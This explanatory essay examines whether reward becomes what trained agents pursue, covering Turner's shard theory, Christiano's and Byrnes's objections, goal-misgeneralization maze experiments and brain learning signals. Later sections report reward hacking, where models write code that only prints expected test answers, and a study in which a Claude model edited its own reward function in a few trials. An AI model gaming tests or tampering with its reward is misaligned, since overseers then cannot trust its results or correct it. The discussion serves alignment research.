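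Turner's reply is strongest for animals and robots, which can't restart after a fatal mistake. It is weaker for an agent in a video game, which can die and restart a million times. The reply also shows only that long training isn't guaranteed to make the reward all that matters. It explains why an agent might never come to want a drug it has never tried, whether because it avoided the drug or never came across it, but not why a child who sits at the same table every day would come to value the juice or the cup more than the reward itself.

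### Small gaps that occur all the time

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Turner in the comments on the essay that incomplete exploration can't plausibly make an agent value the task instead of the reward unless the two match perfectly in practice, which he thinks they hardly ever do. If people score a system's answers, for example, the system can almost always do slightly better by predicting which answer will get the highest score than by trying to do the task. This gap is present in ordinary episodes, so the system can discover it without reaching unusual states. Once a system understands the world well enough to make such predictions, Christiano usually expects gradient descent to select for making them.

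He accepts that Turner's account is plausible if the reward matches the task almost perfectly except in a few extreme situations, such as when the system seizes control of its own reward.

The mathematics supports Christiano on the direction of the push, but the push can be very weak. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for doing the task and 1.01 for aiming for the score, and it aims for the score 1% of the time. The average policy gradient update is $p(1-p)(R_1-R_0)$, so with a learning rate of 1, the weight behind aiming for the score rises by only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.0001, per update. Without noise, the model would need about 10,800 updates to aim for the score half the time. If the gap in reward were 1 instead of 0.01, it would need about 110.

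The starting probability matters just as much. If the model at first aims for the score only 0.1% of the time, training with the gap of 0.01 takes about 101,000 updates. In 2025 Turner added a note to his essay conceding that he hadn't realised in 2022 that pretraining a language model could make thoughts about reward available early in reinforcement learning.

Byrnes raised a different objection in the same discussion. Other influences on the weights, such as regularization, might favour one policy even if another consistently earned slightly more. (Regularization means adding a preference for simpler solutions, often for smaller weights.)

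The light and the sound can also test this. The light now stands for a finished task and is always present at a strength of 3. The sound stands for the judge's opinion, which is 0.9 on half the trials and 1.1 on the rest, and always equals the reward. The gap is now small but present on every trial. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent needs only about 50 trials to reach nearly the same division as before, with 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for the opinion. The small remaining errors then slowly move the credit to the opinion, halving the task's share about every 7,700 trials. If the opinion is 0.7 or 1.3 instead, the share halves about every 860 trials. So the model behaves as Christiano predicts, but a gap one-third the size takes nine times as long to have the same effect.

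Suppose that each weight also shrinks by 0.01% per trial, a common form of regularization called weight decay. The task's share then falls no further than about 0.47 with the smaller gap and 0.10 with the larger one, however long training continues. The exact figures depend on the strengths chosen for the cues, but Byrnes's objection can hold even when the regularization is slight.

### Rare gaps in a maze

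Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied gaps that are large but rare. They trained agents to control a mouse in randomly generated mazes. In one set of mazes, the mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner. An agent that always went to that corner would fail only in the few mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

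Their theory shows how training can fail to eliminate such an agent. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of mazes in which the cheese is not in the corner. Always going to the corner then lowers the average return by at most $\alpha$. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it can stop at one that pursues the corner. For example, if 1% of mazes are of this kind and the tolerance is 0.02, the final score would not rule out such a policy. This shows only that the agent could learn a mistaken goal, not that it will.

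The team trained agents with PPO, varied $\alpha$ between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and tested the agents where the two goals required different behaviour. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents kept pursuing the corner until about 10% of the training mazes put the cheese elsewhere. The result was similar in a harder task, where the mouse needed keys to open rewarded chests and could learn to collect more keys than it could use. But when the cheese was usually on a dish, agents learned to pursue the cheese once about 1% of the mazes separated the two. Training for much longer made only a slight difference in the dish mazes.

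An agent can therefore keep pursuing a correlate of reward through a long training run, even with fairly regular corrections. The difference between the corner and the dish also suggests that some correlates are much harder to dislodge than others. The learning rule can't explain this difference, because all the agents used PPO. The comparison is therefore a poor test of learning rules, and it isn't a direct test of Christiano's argument either, which concerns small, constant gaps.

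Choosing the mazes differently helped more than training for longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that train more often on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If an agent ignores the cheese, these tend to be the mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner, so the agent sees many more of them. With these methods, it was enough in the corner task for 1% of the mazes to be separating ones, and the most advanced version worked in all three tasks even at 1 in 100,000. That version relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each maze, which trainers usually don't have. When the methods estimated that return from experience, they did less well, and in the task with keys one of them did worse than ordinary training.

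When training succeeded in the corner and dish mazes, the mouse learned to go to the cheese. But the cheese is also a correlate of reward, and reaching it was rewarded in every maze. The corrections could teach the mouse to ignore the corner or the dish, but they couldn't show whether it pursued the cheese or the reward.

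## What does shard theory claim about reinforced thoughts?

Shard theory gives a reason to expect that the mouse was pursuing the cheese. It holds that reward strengthens the thinking that led up to it, and a mouse running through a maze is presumably keeping track of cheese and walls rather than a reward signal. Quintin Pope, who developed the theory with Turner, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that reward is the chisel that shapes a learner's values and is distinct from the values themselves.

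In shard theory, reinforcement forms shards, which are context-dependent influences on decisions. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by chance. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the link between seeing a bright red disc and reaching for it. If crying later brings a red disc within reach, the reward strengthens the crying as well, and the crying and reaching become linked. Udell expects larger shards to grow from such chains and eventually to draw on a detailed model of the world.

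### The pizza, thought by thought

Turner's main example, in the 2022 essay on his website TurnTrout, is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers a reward, and credit assignment makes the thoughts responsible for it more likely in similar situations. Turner suggests five such thoughts. Two are that seeing friends will be fun and that the pizza shop is nearby. The other three are closer to rules for action: after ordering at a till, take out your wallet; if you're hungry and the pizza in front of you is yours, lift a slice; if the slice is near your mouth and you aren't already chewing, bite.

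Strengthening the last of these makes the person better at eating. Strengthening the first, the thought about seeing friends, looks more like building a value, because someone who wants to see friends will find another way to do it if the pizza shop is closed. But that thought may have come an hour before the bite, and the traces at striatal synapses last only a few seconds, so a brain would need learned predictions or memories to assign credit that far back.

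None of the five thoughts is about reward. Turner then supposes that the person had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". In that case, credit assignment correctly strengthens that thought, and the person will more often act in order to get reward. If this keeps happening, they may come to care about reward for its own sake. But this person also had ordinary thoughts, such as noticing that they had arrived at the shop, and Turner expects those to receive some of the credit.

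So reward doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward. Turner makes the same point with a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button changes how it thinks. It could now press the button itself, but its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, which give it no reason to. If it can foresee the effect, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of binning rubbish. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin despite knowing how rewarding it is.

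The argument depends partly on the learning rule. In the earlier example, the light can stand for thoughts about pizza, and the sound for a thought about reward that is a tenth as active. Gradient descent gives each thought influence in proportion to the square of its activity, so the thought about reward gains a hundredth as much influence as the thoughts about pizza, or about 1% of the total. Under the equal-steps rule, it gains a tenth as much, or about 9% of the total.

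### Which thoughts count as responsible?

For a policy gradient, a thought is "responsible" exactly to the extent that it affected the probability of the actions taken. It's much less clear what the word means for a brain. Shard theory assumes that genes build simple reward circuits beneath the cortex, which respond to things like sugar, while the cortex starts out nearly blank and learns its concepts from experience. A circuit that detects sugar can't detect a thought about friends, so it can't pick out the thoughts that deserve credit.

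Udell suggests that such a circuit could follow a primitive rule of strengthening whatever computations have just changed. In a more specific version, a reward strengthens everything that ran during the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before that. He offers this as a plausible example and cites no recordings to support it.

Suppose the child became thirsty five minutes before getting the juice, decided to go to the kitchen two minutes before, thought of a few notes of a tune ten seconds before, and reached for the cup one second before. The table compares Udell's rule with an eligibility trace that halves every second and with a policy gradient that uses one final reward.

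| Thought or action | Udell's 30-second rule | Decaying trace | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst, throughout | No credit | 2 | Depends on its effect |
| Deciding to go to the kitchen | No credit | Almost 0 | Depends on its effect |
| The tune | Full credit | 0.001 | No credit |
| Reaching | Full credit | 0.5 | Depends on its effect |

The thirst has the largest trace because the trace grows every second the thirst is active. Under Udell's rule the thirst gets no credit, because it was already there when the 30 seconds began. A brain that followed his rule would have trouble turning any long-lasting motive into a value, even one behind everything the child did. Shard theory therefore makes quite different predictions depending on which rule it is combined with.

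Udell accepts that his rule would also strengthen random twitches, an effect he calls splash damage. He expects the twitches to become no more than tics, because a twitch is as likely to lead to a bad outcome as a good one. His expectation holds only if punishments balance the rewards or the brain measures reward against what it expected. The child's idle tune kept getting stronger under the coincidence rule because neither condition held.

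Thoughts that regularly help bring reward keep getting stronger. Udell concludes that a simple learner will acquire many of the correlates of reward, rather than settle on a single one at random.

### Why would credit assignment improve with age?

Udell admits that shard theory explains some things about people poorly, and he thinks the biggest puzzle is probably that credit assignment seems to improve over a lifetime. Older people are better at noticing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new punishment. If a fixed circuit beneath the cortex assigns the credit, a better understanding of the world shouldn't improve it. Udell wonders whether shards learn to influence which memories the brain trains on, and so strengthen themselves or weaken competing shards, but he calls this idea underexplained.

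The way dopamine works makes parts of the puzzle look easier. A reward prediction error depends on learned predictions, so even a fixed rule will assign credit better as the predictions improve. The cortex may also learn to separate the cup from the parent's voice, so that dopamine can credit one without the other.

Memory might explain the long delays. Suppose a man remembers a joke that hurt a friend last week, and winces two seconds later. Because the thought of the joke is so recent, a rule with a short window could still weaken his tendency to make such jokes. This is speculative, and it doesn't explain why he winces. If he winces because he cares about his friend, his existing values help determine which of his dispositions weaken. Small early differences between two people could then widen, even if their reward circuits and later experiences were the same.

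### Do brains and networks build values alike?

Pope also claims that brains and deep networks have largely the same inductive biases. This could be false even if credit assignment builds values in both. Networks would then acquire shards as people do, but might acquire different ones from the same rewards.

One of his arguments is that a simple linear formula can predict activity in the brain's language areas from the activity inside a language model processing the same text. The predictions are much better with a trained model than with an untrained one. But the earlier comparison of e-prop with backpropagation through time found that networks trained by either method resembled brain recordings about equally well, so this kind of resemblance may reveal little about the learning rule.

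Pope also argues that learning is noisy in both brains and networks, and that this noise pushes both towards solutions in wide valleys. This may be right, but the biologically plausible rules that Liu, Ghosh and colleagues tested settled in narrower valleys than backpropagation did.

Finally, Pope argues that inductive biases come mostly from the data. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle of radius 1. After training, small changes to its weights tended to make the whole circle larger or smaller instead of adding a bump around a single point. The network had become quicker to learn things that fitted the pattern in its data, and he expects brains to do the same.

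Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that people and networks learn from very different data, so this argument gives reason to expect different results. Pope agreed in part, but replied that blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people despite a large difference in experience. This suggests that human values can survive big changes in the data, but it's weak evidence about learning rules because blind and sighted people presumably share the same learning rule.

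If Pope is right about shared biases, replacing the brain's learning rule with backpropagation should change a learner's values very little. One can therefore accept shard theory's account of how reward builds values and still think the difference between the two learning rules hardly matters.

### Turner's limits and his concession

In a note from November 2022, Turner corrected his essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, adding that reward can also create new ones. In another from September 2023, he restricted the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without planning in a model of the world. He expects to draw similar conclusions about other methods, but suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into searching for good actions while it runs. He accepts that AIXI,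 a theoretical agent that explicitly searches for the actions with the most expected reward, would pursue reward.

He says only that the choice of algorithm "might matter" to whether an agent ends up pursuing reward, though he expects the whole setup to substantially affect which values grow. He also suggests that training an agent on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could favour reward as a motive, because every task can strengthen a thought about reward, while thoughts specific to one task gain strength only in that task.

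This effect could be large. Suppose a thought about reward and each task's own thought are equally active, and gradient descent starts with neither having any influence. After training on one task, each has half the influence. After ten tasks, the thought about reward has about 91% of it. Even if that thought is only a tenth as active as the others, it reaches half the influence after 100 tasks. But any other thought the tasks have in common, such as one about doing what the user asked, would gain just as much.

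Turner's 2025 concession concerns when an agent starts to think about reward. In 2022 he had argued that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if these thoughts came early, before other values had developed. That seems to fit people, who care about their friends long before they hear about dopamine. He answered the question of why an early agent wouldn't think about reward by asking why it wouldn't think about the blue walls of the room where it was trained.

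A pretrained language model is different because it has been trained on a great deal of text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before it receives any reward. Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward, and he considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to pursue reward. The mechanism in his theory hasn't changed, but the same learning rule can produce a different motive when the learner starts with different thoughts.

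### Is reward the target after all?

An answer in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* challenges Turner's claim even for the methods he restricted it to. Suppose a programmer uses REINFORCE to train a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the programmer stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left. The programmer then trains a network with a memory, gives it its past rewards as input, and swaps the levers repeatedly during training. If the programmer then freezes this network's weights and swaps the levers again, it fails perhaps five times and then changes levers.

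Simple arithmetic shows why it might wait that long. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each failure then triples the odds that the levers have been swapped. If the odds start at 1 to 100, they are 81 to 100 after four failures and 243 to 100 after five, so the fifth failure makes a swap more likely than not.

The example shows that a policy gradient can produce an agent that follows the reward when the reward moves. Both networks learned by REINFORCE, so the difference between them came from the memory, the record of past rewards, and the repeated swaps. The example doesn't show that the second network would choose reward over finishing a task, because here the only task is to get the reward.

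A neuroscientist in the same thread argues that people also optimise for reward, but do it badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a lifetime of perfect experiences. The neuroscientist suggests they refuse because the thought of abandoning loved ones is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasures on offer. He or she expects people who reason better to come closer to maximising reward. Another commenter replies that many very rational people choose what they hold dear over their own pleasure. Even if clever people were slightly more hedonistic on average, this wouldn't make reward the real target for everyone.

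One could separate the two explanations by adding a pill that removes any distress about leaving. Someone who cares only about reward should take the pill and enter the machine. Someone who cares about their family should refuse both, even if distress is what normally reminds them to. Most people would probably say they would refuse, but that is easy to say about an imaginary machine and is weak evidence of what they would do.

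The slides by de Font Reaulx describe how reward could play an important role without being the target. On this view, the mind tries to obtain basic value, and reward signals are evidence of how much basic value something has. Similarly, someone who wants a warm house may use a thermometer to guide what they do, but heating only the thermometer wouldn't satisfy them.

### Values that reward did not build

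People also acquire values in ways that don't obviously involve reward. *Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that people learn by imitation and instruction as well as by conditioning. Conscious plans can also override conditioned habits, as when someone reaches for juice, remembers their diet and drinks water. One commenter there accepts shard theory for very basic reinforcement learners, but asks whether larger systems that run for longer might develop higher-level goals.

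Shard theorists answer the point about conscious control by saying that the plan to stay healthy is itself a shard. Udell gives the example of a student who turns down their best law school offer because going there would make them more selfish. The student foresees that the school would reward selfishness, and their other values are still strong enough to outweigh that tendency.

Their answer about imitation is less satisfying. Udell says that reward alone carries too little information to train a capable mind, so the brain probably also learns by predicting its next sensory input. Pope thinks that most human thinking comes from this kind of learning, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. On this view, people can learn a great deal from others. But if a child gets both the idea of generosity and the belief that it is admirable from stories, the rule that assigns credit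 for reward explains less of how the child came to value it.

Pope himself describes an experiment that poses a different problem. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, even though they had never found salt water pleasant.

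Filan pointed out that a rule that only strengthens or weakens behaviour can't explain this. Pope follows Byrnes in suggesting that an innate circuit had learned which things predict salt, and that a salt-deprived brain could then make those things attractive. So an animal can pursue something that all its past reinforcement has discouraged, if it has learned what the thing is like.

### Reward hacking and what would refute the theory

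Without a stated credit rule, shard theory can explain almost any value after the fact. If the child ends up loving red cups, thoughts about the cup must have received credit, and if not, they must not have. Udell calls the theory a research programme that will probably not work out, though he considers its competitors poorly supported too. A rule as specific as his 30-second one would at least make the theory testable. An experimenter could give two groups of animals the same cue and the same reward, but start the cue 20 seconds before the reward for one group and leave it on for several minutes for the other.

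Turner has made firmer predictions about reward itself. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. Language models often cheat on their tasks, for instance by writing code that just prints the answers a test expects. Turner calls this specification gaming, because the model has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification. A reward optimiser would instead try to increase the reward number itself, perhaps by overwriting the function that calculates it. He draws this distinction in reply to the many people who have taken reward hacking as proof that reward is the models' goal.

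A model that prints the answers may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned to pursue passing tests, which is just another correlate of reward. Turner adds that the model's written reasoning doesn't establish which motive it has, even when that reasoning mentions reward. The model may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

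Turner's main evidence is Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which trained a Claude model on increasingly serious forms of cheating and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper. It's weaker evidence that the model didn't pursue reward, because a model could do that by choosing whatever scores best, without editing the function. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is doing this.

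He predicts that no standard reinforcement learning run will produce a model that, when clearly forced to choose between getting more reward and finishing its task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. To count against him, the model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and must do all this without instructions or demonstrations that tell it to maximise reward. Such a result would refute his claim about what trained systems pursue. To show whether the learning rule was responsible, someone would have to repeat the training with a different rule and keep everything else the same.

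## What does the theory of brain-like AI claim about separate learning signals?

Shard theory leaves open which thoughts a reward strengthens. Steven Byrnes proposes, more specifically, that the thought active when the reward arrives gets the credit. He adds that many parts of the brain don't learn from the main reward signal, because different circuits have different training signals. He developed this account to study the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and think by methods similar to the brain's.

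### A learner and a teacher in one brain

In *Two subsystems*, part of an introductory series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Its outputs are useless at first, such as twitches, and experience gradually shapes it. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits. It sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem, and it can also act by itself. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape growing overhead, often a bird, connects directly to a circuit for running away.

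The steering subsystem needs its own senses for this because genes can't specify in advance which cells in the visual cortex might learn to represent birds, and so can't connect those cells to the circuit for running away. Rewards pose the same problem, which shard theory also describes, because an innate circuit can detect sugar but not a learned concept such as getting out of debt.

Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the steering subsystem's signals from what the cortex is currently representing. He expects hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and nearby structures. One might predict a sweet taste, another pain in the arm and another goosebumps. A particularly important one predicts valence, meaning how good or bad the current thought is overall. Each learns from the errors in its own predictions. The steering subsystem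 combines their predictions with information from the body, and the result determines whether a thought persists or gives way to another.

### One bite of cake

Byrnes's worked example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When someone takes a first bite, the steering subsystem detects the sweetness and produces a positive valence. The concept of eating this cake is active in the cortex at the time, so the Thought Assessors connect it with sweetness and with things going well. When the person later thinks of ordering some, the plan includes that concept, so it gets a positive valence, stays in mind and leads to action. If the person is very nauseous, the same plan immediately becomes unappealing, although they still know just as much about the cake.

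Suppose the predicted valence is a weighted sum of the active concepts. During the first bite, the cake is active at strength 1 and the café at 0.5. The bite brings a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the cake's weight becomes 0.5 and the café's becomes 0.25. The predicted valence is now 0.5 for eating the cake at home and 0.25 for sitting in the café without cake, with the café fully in mind. So this rule also gives some credit to correlates of reward. Byrnes gives the example of a person who wins a prize and credits either their skill or their lucky underwear.

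His proposal also helps with long delays. In ordinary TD learning, credit can move backwards one short step at a time, and Byrnes calculates that a holiday planned a month ahead would be about ten million steps away. But the idea of the holiday is active both during the planning and on the beach, so credit it receives on the beach immediately makes it attractive at home. If the child at the table kept the idea of getting juice in mind all the way to the kitchen, one sip would be enough to credit it.

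Udell's 30-second rule would give such a long-held idea no credit, so the two accounts differ on some of the thoughts most likely to become values.

What a circuit can learn also depends on which inputs it receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but not the other way round. Byrnes suggests that the circuit that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sights and sounds. If so, it could never learn to predict nausea from a sound, whatever learning rule it used.

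Byrnes also uses separate predictions to explain the salt-deprived rats. The steering subsystem could act on the prediction of salt and override the prediction that the sprayer was bad, whereas a single prediction of overall reward would have indicated only that the sprayer was bad.

### Two signals for one song

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes argues that a single reward signal sometimes can't teach an animal what it needs to learn. A young songbird, for example, has to learn to sing well and has to divide its time between practising and finding food. If better singing brings more reward, a poor singer will find practice unrewarding when it most needs to practise. Rewarding worse singing instead would get the bird to practise, but it would learn to sing badly.

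Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 1, and looking for food brings a reward of 0.5. If the reward for practice equals the quality, a beginner with a quality of 0.2 gets only 0.2 from practice, so it looks for food instead. If the reward is 1 minus the quality, the beginner gets 0.8 from practice, but every improvement reduces the reward. Rewarding the improvement itself also fails, because a slow learner that improves by 0.01 per session would get almost nothing.

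Byrnes proposes using both signals. The circuit that controls the notes receives more reward for a better song, and the circuit that allocates time receives more reward for practising when the song is bad. In this example, the bird would practise until the quality reached 0.5, and its notes would improve throughout.

In principle, a bird that predicted its long-term return could manage with one reward, because practice leads to better songs later. But a young bird has never learned a song before, so it has no experience to learn that prediction from.

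Byrnes cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that songbirds use separate signals. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes related findings, in which dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising alone. This is good evidence for a special signal about the quality of the notes, but it doesn't show that another circuit gets more reward for practising when the song is worse.

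The article also notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where flies learn associations. This supports the idea of several teaching signals, as do the rodent dopamine signals for actions and neutral cues, but it is much less certain that animals have as many as Byrnes proposes.

### Ned and the spider

Byrnes also imagines a man called Ned, whose whole brain is trained by one signal. After any very bad event, backpropagation through time changes synapses throughout Ned's brain to make such events less likely. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

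Some of the changes are useful, such as making another camping trip less appealing. But Ned also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes thinks that brains avoid this wishful thinking by not using the main reward signal to train perception. In his view, low-level sensory areas learn only by predicting their inputs.

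Whether Ned would get more reward by keeping his eyes shut depends on what the bad signal measures. Suppose the spider bites him 10% of the time if he looks, because he can usually get away, and 60% of the time if he keeps his eyes shut. The table gives his average reward under different penalties.

| Penalty | Eyes open | Eyes shut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a bite | –0.1 | –0.6 | Open |
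| 1 for seeing the spider | –1 | 0 | Shut |
| 1 for a bite, 0.3 for seeing the spider | –0.4 | –0.6 | Open |
| 1 for a bite, 0.8 for seeing the spider | –0.9 | –0.6 | Shut |

If only bites count, a method that follows the gradient will eventually teach Ned to look. It will also teach him to recognise spiders, which helps him escape. A single event can still teach him the wrong thing. If he looks and the spider bites him anyway, a policy gradient makes looking less likely, just as it reinforced the child's irrelevant singing. If he looks half the time, though, he gets six times as many bites with his eyes shut, and those make looking more likely. But Ned may not meet enough spiders for the misleading events to average out.

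Byrnes later made the role of the penalty explicit in *Reward Function Design*, which argues that genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that is nearby and out of sight. An animal penalised only for seeing the spider would close its eyes and feel better. A real animal also feels pain from the bite, so the outcome would depend on the relative size of the two penalties, as in the last two rows.

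Separate training signals solve only part of Ned's problem. Keeping reward away from the visual system can prevent him from mistaking a spider for something harmless, which is a failure of perception. But it doesn't stop reward from teaching him to close his eyes, because that is an action, and reward has to be able to train actions.

### What a stop-gradient prevents

Ordinary artificial agents already avoid some of this problem. A policy gradient treats the reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't calculate how changing the network's own spider detector would change the penalty. The problem arises when the penalty comes from a detector that is itself learning, and backpropagation can reach the detector through the penalty.

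Suppose a detector should output 1 when a spider is present, and actually outputs $w$. Its prediction loss, the measure of its inaccuracy, is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. The agent also suffers a penalty of $c$ times the output. If backpropagation reduces both together, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + cw$$

The slope is $w - 1 + c$, so learning stops at $w = 1 - c$. With $c = 0.3$, the detector settles at 0.7 and underestimates the chance of a spider. A stop-gradient between the penalty and the detector removes the second term from the detector's training, so $w$ settles at 1. Reward can still train the actions that use the detector's output.

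A stop-gradient doesn't prevent the agent from closing its eyes, and it has a drawback. A network that learns only to predict images gets little training signal from small things, even dangerous ones. If a spider covers 5 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, it makes up 0.05% of what the network has to predict. The network might never develop a spider detector, and the stop-gradient prevents reward from helping to create one. Byrnes thinks that some higher visual areas in the brain have a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. That would encourage Ned to notice the spider even though seeing it is unpleasant.

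If the brain separates perception from reward in this way, the cortex's rule for learning to predict could affect values at least as much as dopamine's rule for assigning credit.

### Rewards that depend on earlier learning

People stay afraid of a spider after they close their eyes. Byrnes attributes this to a learned predictor that helps produce the penalty. After learning from spiders in view, the predictor also responds to the thought of a spider nearby, and this triggers a real penalty.

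This works only if the predictor sometimes stops learning. Suppose it outputs 0.8 when Ned closes his eyes. If it keeps learning, with a target of 0 because no spider is visible and a learning rate of 0.5, its output falls to 0.4 and then 0.2, so closing his eyes soon brings relief. If learning pauses while his eyes are shut, the output stays at 0.8.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes explains compassion in a similar way. Innate detectors for things like faces and voices train a predictor when other people are present. The learning rate is zero when nobody is there, but the predictor still responds to thoughts about people. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the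 aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself and his experiences away from other people haven't taught him to stop minding.

If Byrnes is right, a detail of the learning rule can determine whether a value lasts. Someone whose predictor kept learning when no one else was there might come to care only about whoever was in the room, even with the same innate detectors and experiences. This would also make it harder to compare learning rules while keeping the reward the same. Two learners with the same innate circuits might still receive different rewards, because their rewards depend on what they have learned. This is a hypothesis about compassion, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data.

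### How much does Byrnes leave to the algorithm?

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes the reward function as a tiny part of the code with a massive influence on behaviour. He complains that a 300-page textbook will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He thinks people and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms, and learn such different things mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things. But people and squirrels also differ in their bodies, senses and brain size, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference in what they learn comes from reward.

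But Byrnes doesn't think reward determines everything. In *The technical alignment problem*, another part of the series, he distinguishes two ways an AI could fail to want what its designer intended. The reward function might reward the wrong things, or the agent might learn to judge plans in a way that doesn't match the reward they would bring. He lists ambiguous rewards and bad credit assignment among the causes of the second failure.

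Byrnes expects further learning to bring an agent's desires closer to the reward function, including any loopholes in it. A designer could try to avoid the loopholes by stopping updates to the agent's desires early, while letting it keep learning about the world. Its desires would then depend more on the order of its experiences and on how it applied old concepts to new situations. So in his account, as in the convergence theorems, the details of learning matter most when learning is incomplete.

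### Wanting the task, the reward or both

An AI rewarded for finishing its work might come to want the work, the reward or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. An agent will want reward only if its world model contains a concept of reward and credit assignment flags that concept as good. Knowing that something is rewarding isn't enough to make an agent want it. Byrnes, for example, knows that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but he has never tried it, and imagining it leaves him mostly indifferent.

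The order in which an agent forms its concepts can greatly affect how much credit each one gets for reward. Suppose thoughts about the task already predict 0.9 of the reward when the agent first forms a concept of reward. If the two concepts are then equally active, they split the remaining 0.1 equally, and their weights end at 0.95 for the task and 0.05 for reward. If the agent had formed both concepts at the start, each weight would have ended at 0.5. Byrnes calls this effect, which is the same as blocking, "finders keepers", because the first concept that predicts the reward well tends to keep the credit.

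This advantage might not last. If the first agent once gets the full reward without doing the task, after predicting only 0.05, a learning rate of 0.5 raises its weight for reward to about 0.53. The agent then assigns value to both the task and the reward.

The agent might also foresee this change and avoid the experience that would cause it, as in Byrnes's example of avoiding cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. This is a more deliberate form of the incomplete exploration in Turner's drug example, because the agent must understand how its own desires change. An agent that cares about its task, like Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, has a reason to avoid easy rewards, while one that already wants reward has a reason to look for them, so small differences in what agents want early in training could grow.

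Besides the reward function, a forecaster would need to know which concepts the agent formed first, how active they were, what it later experienced and how well it understood itself. The human case suggests a mixture of desires is possible, since Byrnes thinks nearly everyone wants to feel good but hardly anyone wants only that. Even a good mixture may be unstable. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses the possibility that an agent's desires about future outcomes would eventually crowd out its desires to be honest or helpful.

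### Objections from neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. According to Byrnes, the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh objects that the term implies that rewards exist in the environment, whereas the brain has to construct them from internal signals. Sennesh also objects that it implies that brains maximise a discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes replies that he uses the term more broadly, so that a child who touches a hot stove and probably won't do it again has learned by reinforcement. This answers the objection to the term, but if brains don't maximise such a sum, we may learn little about human values from theorems about learners that do.

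Byrnes's division of the brain also resembles the "triune brain", a popular theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution added a limbic system and then a neocortex to an ancient reptilian brain. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. This objection doesn't apply to his own division, because he separates brain regions by whether they learn from scratch, not by their age.

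It is uncertain how sharp the division is. In 2021, Byrnes wrote that the hypothalamus and brainstem seem to do no learning at all. According to the Asterisk article, which is sympathetic to his theory, they can change throughout life, though far less than the cortex. If reward could train the circuits that calculate it, those circuits might learn to produce more reward for no good reason, much as Ned's visual system learned not to see spiders.

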